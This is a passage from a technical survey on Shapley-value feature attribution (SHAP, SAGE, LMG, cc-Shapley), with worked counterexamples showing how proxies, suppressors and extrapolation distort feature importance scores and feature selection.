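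Kernels cause a more serious problem. A kernel measures the similarity between cases, which lets a support vector machine draw curved boundaries. The Gaussian kernel that Tripathi and colleagues use computes this similarity from the distance between two cases across all features in the coalition. The classifier has no separate weight for each feature, so it cannot ignore a new feature by setting a weight to zero.

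An example with four training cases shows the effect. Two positive cases share one value of $X_1$, and two negative cases share another value far away. With $X_1$ alone, the kernel treats the two cases in each class as identical, so one bump per class fits them. The squared norm of the classifier is close to 2, and for $C \ge 1$ the regularised objective is about 1. If a second feature puts all four cases far apart from one another, the classifier needs a separate bump for each case. The squared norm then rises to about 4 and the objective to about 2. Adding the feature therefore lowers the coalition's value, even though the objective is the same for every coalition.

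In the kernel experiments, the set of features with negative SVEA varied between trials on two of the four real datasets. On a third, a thyroid dataset, the set shared no features with the one from the linear game. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the erratic results to the loss of monotonicity and recommend linear classifiers unless the application requires something else. They also argue that the Shapley value is hard to justify without monotonicity, because it assumes that all the players will join together.

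The Shapley formula and its axioms apply to any value function with $v(\varnothing) = 0$, including one that can decrease as features are added. In the kernel game, however, contributions may be negative, so a feature with a Shapley value of exactly zero may still add to the value of some coalitions.

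## Proofs for a known distribution: credit for features the optimal classifier ignores

Many of the problems in the classification game come from training error, the restriction to linear classifiers, or a cut-off that changes with the number of columns. A population game avoids these problems because we know the distribution and every coalition gets the best classifier its features allow. Even then, the Shapley formula gives credit to features that $\eta$ does not depend on, sometimes more than it gives to features that $\eta$ does depend on.

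### When a score is exactly zero

Let $\eta_S(x_S) = P(Y = 1 \mid X_S = x_S)$ be the probability of the positive label given only the features in $S$. Suppose classifiers report a probability and the loss is strictly proper, as log loss and squared error are for a binary label. Then $\phi_j = 0$ if and only if $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ given $X_S$ for every coalition $S$ of the other features.

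To prove this, take any coalition $S$ without $j$. The best classifiers for $S$ and $S \cup \{j\}$ are $\eta_S$ and $\eta_{S \cup \{j\}}$. Since $\eta_S$ is also available as a classifier for $S \cup \{j\}$, adding $j$ cannot raise the minimum loss. Because a strictly proper loss has only one minimiser, the two minimum losses are equal only if $\eta_{S \cup \{j\}} = \eta_S$ with probability one. For a binary label, this means that $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ given $X_S$. Each marginal contribution is therefore zero if this independence holds and positive if it fails. Since no contribution is negative, $\phi_j$ is zero only if all of them are zero.

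Raskutti and colleagues use the same argument for one coalition, the set of all the other features. Zheng and Raskutti use it for dropping several features at once. The theorem applies it to every coalition, because the Shapley formula uses them all.

The result fits an older classification of features by Ron Kohavi and George John, which *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) restates. A feature is strongly relevant if the label depends on it given all the other features, weakly relevant if the label depends on it given only some subset of them, and irrelevant if neither holds. The population Shapley value is zero for irrelevant features and positive for all others. Pure noise is irrelevant and gets zero, while a proxy is weakly relevant and gets a positive score even though it has zero weight in $\eta$. A positive score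 therefore does not show whether a feature is weakly or strongly relevant.

A low but nonzero score guarantees much less. The formula gives weight $1/n$ to the contribution $X_j$ makes when added to all the other features, and no contribution is negative, so dropping $X_j$ raises the minimum loss by at most $n\phi_j$. With 20 features and a score of 0.01, the loss could rise by as much as 0.2.

The 0-1 loss and the hinge loss give a weaker theorem. Learning $X_j$ splits the cases that share a value of $x_S$ into subgroups, whose probabilities of a positive label average to $\eta_S(x_S)$. The lowest error rate at probability $p$ is $\min(p, 1-p)$, which is linear on each side of one half. If all the subgroups lie on the same side, their average error equals that of the whole group, so the error falls only if the more probable label differs between subgroups. The minimum hinge loss is twice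 the minimum error rate, so the same condition applies.

Under these losses, $\phi_j = 0$ therefore means only that $X_j$ never improves the best guess, whichever other features are known. For example, the coin that moves $\eta$ between 0.6 and 0.9 has $\phi_j = 0$.

### The chain

Zheng and Raskutti show how much credit proxies can receive in a chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$. The outcome is numeric and the loss is squared error, so $v(S)$ is the variance of $Y$ that the features in $S$ explain. The figures in their table match a chain in which $X_1$ has variance 1 and each later variable equals the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1.

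Only $X_3$ has weight, because nothing earlier in the chain helps to predict $Y$ once $X_3$ is available. Alone, $X_1$ explains a variance of 1, $X_2$ explains 2 and $X_3$ explains 3. A coalition explains as much variance as its member closest to $Y$ does alone.

| Features already present | $X_1$ adds | $X_2$ adds | $X_3$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One (average of the two cases) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
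| Both others | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

The two zero-weight features get 7/6 of a total of 3, or 39%. They also get 39% when the target is a label. If each variable in the chain is a fair coin that matches the one before it 90% of the time, and $Y$ is the last coin, the three features explain 64% of the label's variance. Their Shapley values are 0.087, 0.161 and 0.391, and the first two belong to the zero-weight features.

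Lengthening the chain makes this worse. With $n$ features of the first kind, the only feature with nonzero weight gets $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ out of a total of $n$. Its share is 29% for ten features and 5% for a hundred.

Fryer and colleagues illustrate the same structure with a taxi ride. Three passengers live along one route, with fares of 3, 7 and 10, and the driver earns the fare of the passenger on board who lives farthest away. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. This is a reasonable way to split the bill, but it gives 40% of the credit to passengers 1 and 2, who add nothing when passenger 3 is on board.

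In their numerical version of the taxi game, however, the credit has a different cause. The outcome is the largest of three independent normal variables with means 5, 10 and 20, plus noise, and the baseline prediction is zero instead of the average outcome. The variables with means 5 and 10 are almost never the largest, so they carry almost no signal about the outcome. They still get 221 of the total credit of 546 because any large number is a better prediction than zero. In a population game, where the baseline is the best constant prediction, they would get almost no credit.

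Within the chain the ranking is at least right. The feature with weight comes first, and there is a general reason for this. Suppose $X_i$ adds nothing to any coalition that contains $X_j$. Then for any $S$ without either of them,

$$v(S \cup \{j\}) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) \ge v(S \cup \{i\}).$$

Adding $X_j$ to any set of other features is at least as valuable as adding $X_i$, so $\phi_j \ge \phi_i$. A noisy copy therefore cannot have a higher Shapley value than its original if the copy's errors are unrelated to everything else.

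$X_2$, which has zero weight, can still outrank a different feature that has nonzero weight. Let $Y = X_3 + X_4 + \text{noise}$, where $X_4$ is independent of the chain and has variance 0.5. $X_4$ adds 0.5 to every coalition, so its Shapley value is 0.5, and the other values do not change. $X_2$ scores 0.83, so any cut-off that keeps $X_4$ also keeps $X_2$.

### Proxies that outrank every feature with weight

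Ma and Tourani study the question with Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows represent direct dependence between variables. They assume that the network is faithful, meaning that the data contain only the independences the diagram implies. The features with weight then form the Markov boundary of the label, the smallest set that makes all other features redundant. This set consists of the label's parents, its children and the children's other parents. Ma and Tourani prove that a feature adds something to every coalition exactly when an arrow connects it to the label. The children's other parents therefore have weight but add nothing to at least one coalition.

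They then construct an example in which a feature outside the Markov boundary gets the highest score. $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent normal variables with variance 4. The outcome $Y$ and a fourth feature $Z$ each equal $X_1 + X_2 + X_3$ plus separate noise, also with variance 4. $Z$ adds no information about $Y$ once the other three features are known. The value function is $R^2$, the fraction of the outcome's variance that a linear regression explains. Averaging over the coalitions of each size gives the following contributions.

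| Features already present | $Z$ adds | $X_1$ adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.563 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Mean (Shapley value) | 0.255 | 0.165 |

$Z$ gets 34% of the total and the other three features get 22% each. Someone who keeps the three highest-scoring features would keep $Z$ and drop a feature that has weight, which lowers $R^2$ from 0.75 to 0.625.

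In another of their examples, one proxy scores higher than all the features with weight combined. The proxy $Q$ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it encodes two fair bits. $A$ and $B$ are copies of these bits, each wrong 5% of the time. The label is positive with probability 0.9 if $A$ and $B$ agree, and 0.05 or 0.15 if they differ, so $\eta$ depends only on $A$ and $B$.

The value function is the accuracy of the best classifier, which is 0.5 without features. $A$ or $B$ alone raises it only to 0.525 (the paper prints 0.0525, but its Shapley values fit 0.525), because each bit is little use without the other. $Q$ contains approximate versions of both bits and reaches 0.8235 alone. $A$ and $B$ together reach 0.9, and adding $Q$ to them doesn't improve accuracy. The Shapley values are 0.219 for $Q$ and 0.090 each for $A$ and $B$, so the redundant feature receives 55% of the total gain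 in accuracy.

$Z$ and $Q$ each summarise several features. The inequality above does not apply to them because it only compares an original feature with copies of itself. Real tables often contain such summaries, for example a credit score alongside the payment records behind it, or a total alongside its parts.

Fryer and colleagues repeated both examples with a million simulated cases and a gradient-boosted tree model. The redundant feature again had the largest aggregate SHAP value, with 1.4 for $Z$ against 1.1 for each of the others. They also varied how often $A$ and $B$ miscopy their bits, and found that $Q$ ranks first only if the error rate is below about 0.2 or above about 0.8.

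SAGE values reversed the order in both examples, with about 1 for $Z$ and 4 for each of the others. This reversal, which Fryer and colleagues count as a success for SAGE, probably depends on how they handled missing features. If the model is optimal and we average over missing features given the observed ones, the SAGE game with squared error is the population game, and $Z$ would score 4.1 and the others 2.6 each. If we draw missing features from their overall distribution, ignoring correlations, the values are 0 for $Z$ and 4 for each of the others, which is close to the reported results. Covert and colleagues define SAGE using the first method, so SAGE as they define it does not avoid the problem.

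### The exclusion debate in regression

Statisticians argued about this credit before Shapley values became popular in machine learning. In 1980 Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed a way to divide $R^2$ among correlated inputs in linear regression. Their method, known as LMG, is the Shapley value of the $R^2$ game.

Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, lists four criteria for such a division. One of them, exclusion, says that an input with a coefficient of zero should get a share of zero. LMG violates it. For two inputs with correlation $\rho$, coefficients $\beta_1, \beta_2$ and variances $v_1, v_2$, the share of the first is

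$$\beta_1^2 v_1 + \beta_1\beta_2\sqrt{v_1 v_2}\,\rho + \tfrac12\big(\beta_2^2 v_2 - \beta_1^2 v_1\big)\rho^2.$$

With $\beta_1 = 0$, this leaves $\tfrac12 \rho^2 \beta_2^2 v_2$, a fraction $\rho^2/2$ of the explained variance. At a correlation of 0.9, the input whose coefficient is zero gets about 40%.

Barry Feldman introduced exclusion as a requirement, arguing that without it an input can look important only because it correlates with inputs in the true model. In *A Theory of Attribution*, Feldman (2007) considers rules that average contributions over orders of entry, possibly with unequal weights. He shows that only the Shapley value and the proportional value meet some consistency conditions. The proportional value satisfies exclusion by giving up equal weights, and how much weight each order gets depends on the data. If a single input adds nothing when it enters last, only the orders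 where it enters last count, and its share is zero.

The choice between the two rules then depends on one axiom. Exclusion gives the proportional value, while Feldman's inclusion axiom gives the Shapley value. Inclusion requires that an input that contributes in some order also contribute in an order with positive weight. The two axioms conflict for a proxy, because it contributes when it enters early and adds nothing when it enters last.

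Grömping accepts exclusion for prediction but not for causal questions. Suppose $X_1$ influences $X_2$ and $X_3$, and only those two influence the outcome directly. The coefficient of $X_1$ is zero, but changing $X_1$ would change the outcome, so a share of zero would mislead someone choosing where to intervene. If instead $X_2$ influences $X_1$ and $X_3$, and $X_1$ has no effect on the outcome, a share of zero is much more sensible. Both causal models lead to the same regression equation, and we cannot tell from the data alone which is right.

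Grömping sees LMG's credit to correlated inputs as a precaution against this uncertainty, and it does keep LMG from dismissing an indirect cause. But the Shapley value depends only on the distribution. If both causal models produce the same distribution, an input with no effect gets the same share as one with an indirect effect, so LMG cannot identify indirect causes.

The proportional value also has difficulties with highly correlated inputs. According to *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022), as two inputs approach perfect correlation, LMG gives them equal shares, while the proportional value gives them shares that depend on the data and the inputs' scales. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015), a review of the field, describes the proportional value as the only known method that satisfies exclusion and never gives a negative share.

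The dispute later moved beyond linear models. Engineers who study simulation models use "Shapley effects" to divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. An input that does not appear in the model's equations can get a substantial share if it correlates with one that does, which the field calls "Shapley's joke". In *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) discuss this problem, extend the proportional value to nonlinear models, and prove that it can identify inputs that the model does not use.

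### Whether the credit is a mistake

Ma and Tourani point out that selecting a fixed number of top-ranked features can miss a member of the Markov boundary. Lowering the threshold to include every member can also admit redundant features that rank above the lowest-ranked member. Both can happen even when the distribution is known and the Shapley values are exact, so more data or better estimation would not help.

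The best case for crediting features that the optimal classifier ignores comes from people who want to describe a prediction problem without dropping any features. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) give the example of genes that are active together because they belong to the same biological pathway. If we measure only what each gene adds to all the others, most of the pathway may look redundant, even though all of it carries the signal. They also list detecting proxy behaviour as a use. An auditor may want to know that a postcode predicts loan defaults even if income and employment already contain that information.

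A proxy's credit also measures how useful the feature is for prediction when others are missing, averaged over the ways they could be missing. This is useful to a hospital whose laboratory results often arrive late, but not when the classifier always has every feature.

Du and colleagues state that measures of what a feature adds to all the others suit selection, data acquisition and compression. They do not claim that credit for features the optimal classifier ignores supports selection, and they warn against reading their own attribution scores as measures of additional predictive value. The two sides therefore agree that a positive score does not show that $\eta$ depends on a feature, which is the point that matters for discarding features.

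### Suppressors

Critics of proxy credit object that a feature gets a share although the optimal classifier ignores it. The objection to crediting suppressors is different. A suppressor gets a share because the optimal classifier uses it, and critics object because it has no association with the label.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the simplest case. One sensor records a signal plus interference, $x_1 = s + d$, and another records only the interference, $x_2 = d$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly, with weights of 1 and $-1$. Gjølbye et al. object to reading these weights as equal importance because the second sensor records none of the signal.

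The Shapley value does distinguish between the two sensors. If $s$ and $d$ are independent with variance 1, sensor 1 alone explains half the variance of $s$, sensor 2 alone explains none, and together they explain all of it, so their Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25. With stronger interference, sensor 2's share rises towards one half, because sensor 1 is then nearly useless without it.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) give the example of an image classifier and a watermark that overlaps an object. The watermark may be unrelated to what the object is, but an optimal model could use it by subtracting it from the object. They call such features non-informative. But $\eta$ depends on a suppressor like this one, and dropping it makes the best possible predictions worse. Under a strictly proper loss, the population theorem therefore guarantees it a positive score.

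The score may still be very low. Fryer and colleagues illustrate this with a "secret holder" game. Player 1 is worth nothing alone. Players 2 and 3 are each worth 7 alone and 7 together, but any team that includes player 1 and at least one other player is worth 10. The Shapley values of players 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 4.

Players 2 and 3 behave like two copies of the same column, and player 1 like a suppressor that helps to interpret it. Player 1 ranks last, although it is the only player whose removal from the full team lowers the team's value. In a related simulation with a numerical outcome, one feature acted only through its interactions with two others. Likelihood-based Shapley values, aggregate SHAP values and SAGE values all ranked that feature last, although it belonged to both of the best pairs.

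### Breakfast before the blood test

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that ordinary Shapley values are unsuitable for explanation because of how they treat suppressors. In their main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to find out whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$), but the patient has eaten breakfast. With $C$ for the carbohydrates eaten and $U$ for noise,

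$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes. $C$ and $U$ are both normally distributed and independent of $Y$. $C$ has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and $U$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

Breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes, but it helps to interpret the glucose reading. A reading of 125 alone implies a 7% probability of diabetes. If the patient ate 30 units of carbohydrates, the probability is 81%, because such a small breakfast does not explain the high reading. With 60 units, it is 3%. Statisticians call $G$ a collider, a variable that two others influence. Conditioning on a collider makes its causes dependent even if they were independent before.

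Martin and Haufe divide the predicted probability for each patient, as SHAP values do. High values of $C$ get negative scores, which a reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. The association between $C$ and $Y$ given $G$ is real and any good classifier should use it, though Martin and Haufe are right to call it spurious as a claim about causes. The lowest possible error rate is 15% with no features or with $C$ alone, 5.0% with $G$ alone, and 1.5% with both, so discarding $C$ as uninformative would more than triple the error rate. In the game that divides the reduction from 15% to 1.5%, $C$ gets 0.017 of 0.135, or 13%.

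The example also exposes a gap in a theorem by Ma and Tourani. They state that if $X_i$ is independent of the label given $X_j$, but not the other way round, then $X_j$ has the higher Shapley value. If we add a third feature to the blood test, a gene that raises the risk of diabetes very slightly, then breakfast is independent of diabetes given the gene, but the gene is not independent of diabetes given breakfast. By the theorem, the gene should score higher. But we can make its effect so small that it scores lower than breakfast, whose score stays near 0.017. The proof relies on the independence still holding when other features are added to the coalition, and here it fails when the glucose reading is added. The theorem holds if $X_i$ adds nothing to any coalition that contains $X_j$, which is the condition used for the chain.

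Martin and Haufe's correction, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, changes how the other features enter the calculation. An ordinary Shapley value asks how learning $X_j$ changes the prediction when we have observed the features in $S$. The cc-Shapley value asks the same question when someone has set the features in $S$ from outside:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)].$$

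Here $do(S)$, a notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means that an intervention fixes the values of $S$, so their usual causes no longer affect them. If a technician could set a patient's glucose to 125, the reading would carry no information about breakfast or diabetes, and the two would remain independent. $C$ therefore gets zero both alone and in the context of $G$. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature with no open path to the label in the causal diagram gets a cc-Shapley value of zero.

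They write that the information in $C$ now counts towards the importance of $G$. In this example, though, setting $C$ has the same effect on the prediction as observing it, so $G$ gets the same score under both methods and the share of $C$ disappears. For the patient with a reading of 125 and 30 units of carbohydrates, the prediction is 0.66 above the average. Ordinary Shapley values assign 0.29 of this to $G$ and 0.37 to $C$. The cc-Shapley values are 0.29 and 0, so they no longer sum to 0.66, which violates the efficiency axiom.

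Their experiments concern the direction of an association more than whether a feature has weight. In one simulation, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. Its cc-Shapley values are positive, but its ordinary Shapley values are negative because two blood-sugar measurements act as colliders. They also generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features and measured how adding a second feature changed the coefficient of the first. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged.

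The correction needs a causal diagram, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that obtaining one usually takes expert knowledge. They also assume that no hidden variable influences several of the others. Computing the score exactly requires two fitted models for every feature and context, so it does not scale to large tables. The deeper limitation for feature selection is that a cc-Shapley value depends on the causal diagram as well as the distribution, whereas $\eta$ depends only on the distribution. The distribution in the breakfast example could also come from a diagram in which $C$ and $G$ both cause $Y$ and the effects of $C$ happen to cancel. Under that diagram, $C$ would keep its credit, although $\eta$ and the best classifier would be the same.

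The correction does not remove the credit given to proxies either. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, setting a feature leads to the same predictions as observing it in every term of the formula. The cc-Shapley values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ therefore equal their ordinary Shapley values, even though the optimal classifier gives neither feature any weight. To satisfy both the critics of proxy credit and the critics of suppressor credit, a score would have to be positive only for features that have weight and also predict the label by themselves. Such a score would give zero to both coins in the XOR example, even though together they determine the label.

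## Constructed counterexamples: SHAP scores of a fixed model

SHAP values divide one prediction of a single trained model $f$ among its input features. Because $f$ always needs a full set of inputs, SHAP has to fill in the features outside a coalition, and the two common ways of doing this differ in how they score features that the model ignores.

### Two ways to fill in missing features

For a case $x$ and a coalition $S$, with $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$, the two value functions are

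$$v^{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v^{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

The first, the conditional value function, is the one used in the earlier definition of SHAP values. It keeps the usual relationship between the missing features and the known ones. The second, the interventional value function, draws the missing features from the whole population, as if someone had set the known features by hand. The two functions are the same when the features are independent.

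Only the interventional function guarantees a SHAP value of zero for a feature that $f$ ignores, because under it, fixing that feature changes neither the output of $f$ nor the distribution of the other missing features.

The fair coin $X_1$ sets $\eta$ to 0.1 or 0.9, and the proxy $X_2$ matches it 80% of the time. Suppose the model $f$ equals $\eta$ exactly, so it predicts 0.9 when $X_1 = 1$ and 0.1 when $X_1 = 0$, and ignores $X_2$. The average prediction is 0.5. When $X_1 = X_2 = 1$, the conditional value of $X_2$ alone is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, because $X_1$ is 1 with probability 0.8 given $X_2 = 1$. The interventional value of $X_2$ alone is 0.5, because setting $X_2$ to 1 leaves $X_1$ a fair coin.

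| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, case (1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Conditional, case (1, 1) | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Conditional, case (1, 0) | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| Interventional, aggregate | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Conditional, aggregate | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Only the interventional score shows that the model ignores $X_2$. The conditional score credits it as a proxy, much as the population game does.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a more extreme example. A model outputs $y^2$ and ignores a second feature $x$. Nearly all cases have $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, but one very rare case has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$. The model outputs 25 for the rare case and about 2.5 on average. Learning either $x = 5$ or $y = 5$ is enough to identify the rare case, so each feature gets half of the difference of about 22.5.

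Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features. Only three features had nonzero coefficients, yet the other seven all had nonzero conditional scores. They point out that this could mislead a fairness audit, because a model that correctly leaves out a protected feature might still appear to use it.

These scores do not violate the null-player axiom, which concerns the value function and not $f$.

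Conditional scores are also harder to compute, because we need to know how the features depend on one another. If we use only training cases that match $x$ exactly, continuous features are a problem because a value may occur just once. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when every value in a case is unique, all features get the same score, because whichever feature is added first identifies the case and gets all the credit. A column of random numbers would then score as high as the best predictor. Averaging over nearby cases helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi find no clear rule for how near the cases should be.

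### Which of the two should a user want?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) use the term "indirect influence debate" for the disagreement over whether to credit features that a model ignores. One side wants to credit such a feature when the model uses a proxy for it, since a lender's model may ignore race but still use a postcode that stands in for it. The other side finds it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the output. Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between value functions as a catch-22 because each has a serious problem.

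With the conditional function, scores depend on which columns we count as players. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent and each raises a prediction by 0.2. If we add a column $C$ that is an exact copy of $B$, then $B$ and $C$ get 0.1 each while $A$ keeps its 0.2, even if the model's predictions stay the same. With enough copies, each copy of $B$ would rank below a much weaker feature.

The interventional function avoids this dependence on unused columns, but it requires evaluating the model on cases that may never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a table with two independent features and a third that is their product. If we fix the first two and take the third from another row, the product is almost always wrong. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's output for them shows how it extrapolates rather than what it learned from the data.

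In practice, most users get interventional scores. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP with a definition based on conditional expectations, but their approximation algorithm, KernelSHAP, samples the missing features independently of the known ones. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional version, the interventional version remains popular because it is much simpler to compute and has easy-to-use software, although it can mislead when features are highly dependent. TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree models, can estimate conditional expectations from the number of training cases in each leaf, but Kumar and colleagues note that it isn't designed to credit features the trees don't use, because the trees contain no information about how those features are distributed.

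*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) credits Sundararajan and Najmi with showing that conditional scores can be nonzero for unimportant features, and then treats the choice of score as a question about what causes the model's output, which is separate from what causes the label. We know the causes of the output exactly because we can change any input and run the model again.

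### A zero describes the model

The interventional score gives zero to the proxy in the table above because the model in that example had learned $\eta$, so the example doesn't show that this score is the better choice for discarding features. If the model had instead relied on $X_2$ and ignored $X_1$, the interventional scores would still describe the model correctly, but they would be zero for $X_1$, which $\eta$ depends on, and positive for the proxy $X_2$.

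The diabetes model shows how easily this can happen. Sundararajan and Najmi trained it with the lasso, a form of linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. When several features carry similar information, the lasso often keeps one and drops the others. Seven features therefore have an interventional score of zero. But the model explains only 35% of the variance in disease progression, and we cannot tell from the zeros whether a better model would use some of those seven.

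The opposite error occurs when a model has fitted noise in its training data, because a correct score then credits the noise.

An interventional score of zero is therefore evidence about $\eta$ only to the extent that $f$ has learned $\eta$. If some combinations of feature values never occur, $\eta$ is undefined there, and even a perfect model's score depends on what the model outputs for those combinations.

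### Zero at every data point

In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) conclude that a small aggregate of interventional SHAP values does not mean one can safely discard the feature, even when the aggregate is exactly zero.

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' counterexample, the data have two features and lie on a ring in the plane, with no cases in the middle or in the corners. The model's output on the ring clearly varies with Feature 1, but the SHAP value of Feature 1 is zero at every point of the ring, and so is its average absolute value. To find such a model, they divided the plane into a grid and treated the output in each cell as an unknown. SHAP values are linear in these outputs, so they could use a linear program to search for a model that depends on Feature 1 as much as possible while that feature's SHAP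 values on the ring stay at zero.

This example is a grid of nine cells, small enough to check by hand. The two features each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1, and each entry is the model's output for that combination. Only the four combinations without brackets occur, each with probability one quarter.

| | $x_2 = -1$ | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = -1$ | (0.8) | 0.4 | (0.8) |
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0.5 | (0.5) | 0.5 |
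| $x_1 = 1$ | (0.2) | 0.6 | (0.2) |

In every case that can occur, the output is $0.5 + 0.1x_1$. Suppose this is also the true $\eta$. The model then makes perfect predictions, and $X_2$ has zero weight.

Consider the case $(1, 0)$, where the model outputs 0.6 and the average output is 0.5. To find what $X_1$ adds alone, we fix $x_1 = 1$ and draw $X_2$ from the population, where it is 0 with probability 0.5 and $-1$ or 1 with probability 0.25 each. The average output is then $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, so the contribution is $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$. If we already know $x_2 = 0$, the average output is 0.5, and learning $x_1 = 1$ raises it to 0.6, a contribution of $+0.1$. The SHAP value of $X_1$ is the average of these two contributions, which is zero.

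The same happens at $(-1, 0)$ with the signs reversed, and at the other two points every contribution is zero. The aggregate SHAP value of $X_1$ is therefore zero. Since the SHAP values must sum to the difference from the average, that whole difference is attributed to $X_2$, which has an aggregate of 0.05. Discarding the lower-scoring feature would remove $X_1$, the only feature that $\eta$ depends on.

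The outputs in the corners make this possible. They don't affect the model's accuracy, because no case falls there, but they enter the average whenever we fix $x_1$ and draw $X_2$ independently. We can cancel the effect that $X_1$ has on real cases by giving the corners the opposite trend. Kumar and colleagues report that other researchers used the same weakness to hide discrimination, with models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

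The conditional value function gives the right answer here. If $x_1 = 1$, the only possible case is $(1, 0)$, so the calculation never uses the corners. The aggregate scores are 0.05 for $X_1$ and zero for $X_2$. In the coin example, the interventional scores were right and the conditional scores gave credit to a proxy. A user who does not know $\eta$ cannot tell which example is closer to their own data.

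A SHAP score of exactly zero at every data point has to be constructed deliberately, and there is no evidence that ordinary training would produce one. Partial cancellation can occur without deliberate construction. Whenever features are dependent, the way a model extrapolates can raise or lower their scores, and even an accurate model can change them by any amount.

### Scores over the extended support

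Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if we check SHAP values on the extended support instead of only on the data. The extended support contains every combination of values that we can form by taking each feature's value separately from its own distribution. In the small example, it contains all nine cells. They show that a feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model ignores the feature there.

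With two features the proof takes a few lines. Let $g_1(x_1)$ and $g_2(x_2)$ be the average outputs when we fix one feature and draw the other from the population, and let $m$ be the average output over the data. The SHAP value of $X_1$ is

$$\phi_1(x) = \tfrac12\big[g_1(x_1) - m\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x_1,x_2) - g_2(x_2)\big].$$

If this is zero everywhere, then $f(x_1, x_2) = g_2(x_2) - g_1(x_1) + m$. Averaging both sides over $x_2$ with $x_1$ fixed gives $g_1(x_1)$ on the left and $-g_1(x_1)$ plus a constant on the right. So $g_1$ is constant, and $f$ does not depend on $x_1$. The averaging step uses the equation at every value of $x_2$, including combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that never occur in the data, so zeros on the data alone do not prove that $f$ is independent of $x_1$.

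With more features, dependence between them makes the averages over different coalitions interact in complicated ways. The general proof splits the SHAP value into the part from coalitions that include the feature and the part from those that do not. The second part cannot depend on the feature, so if the total is zero, the first part cannot either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the theory of Lie algebras to show that we can then work backwards from the first part to $f$.

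In practice, scores are small rather than zero. For this case they replace the data distribution with the extended distribution, in which every feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the rest. If a model with outputs between 0 and 1 has $d$ features, and one of them has an aggregate SHAP value of at most $\varepsilon$ under the extended distribution, then some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

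$$E^*\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] < d^2\varepsilon,$$

where $E^*$ is the average over the extended distribution.

The bound is weak unless the aggregate score is very small. Predicting one half for every input always gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25 relative to such a model, so the bound adds nothing once $d^2\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.25. With 20 features, the aggregate score must be below about 0.0006 to support any conclusion. The average also includes feature combinations that never occur, and if the features depend strongly on each other, real cases may make up only a small part of it.

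The procedure is to shuffle each column of the data table separately, which breaks the links between features but keeps the values in each column, and then run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table and average the absolute scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP's own output, with an extra term for its sampling error. This bound holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly.

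In the nine-cell example, shuffling raises the aggregate score of $X_1$ from zero to 0.05, so a user would no longer discard $X_1$. The score of $X_2$ stays at 0.05, although $X_2$ has zero weight in $\eta$, because the model depends on $X_2$ in the corners. Shuffling protects against dropping a feature that the model depends on, but it does not identify features that could be left out of $\eta$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features, and offer theirs to people who already use SHAP for this purpose.

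### An "irrelevant" feature with the largest score

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object to SHAP values on different grounds. They study classifiers whose binary features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every combination of values can occur and the two value functions agree. They also compute the scores exactly. In some of these classifiers, a feature that they call irrelevant to the prediction has the largest SHAP value.

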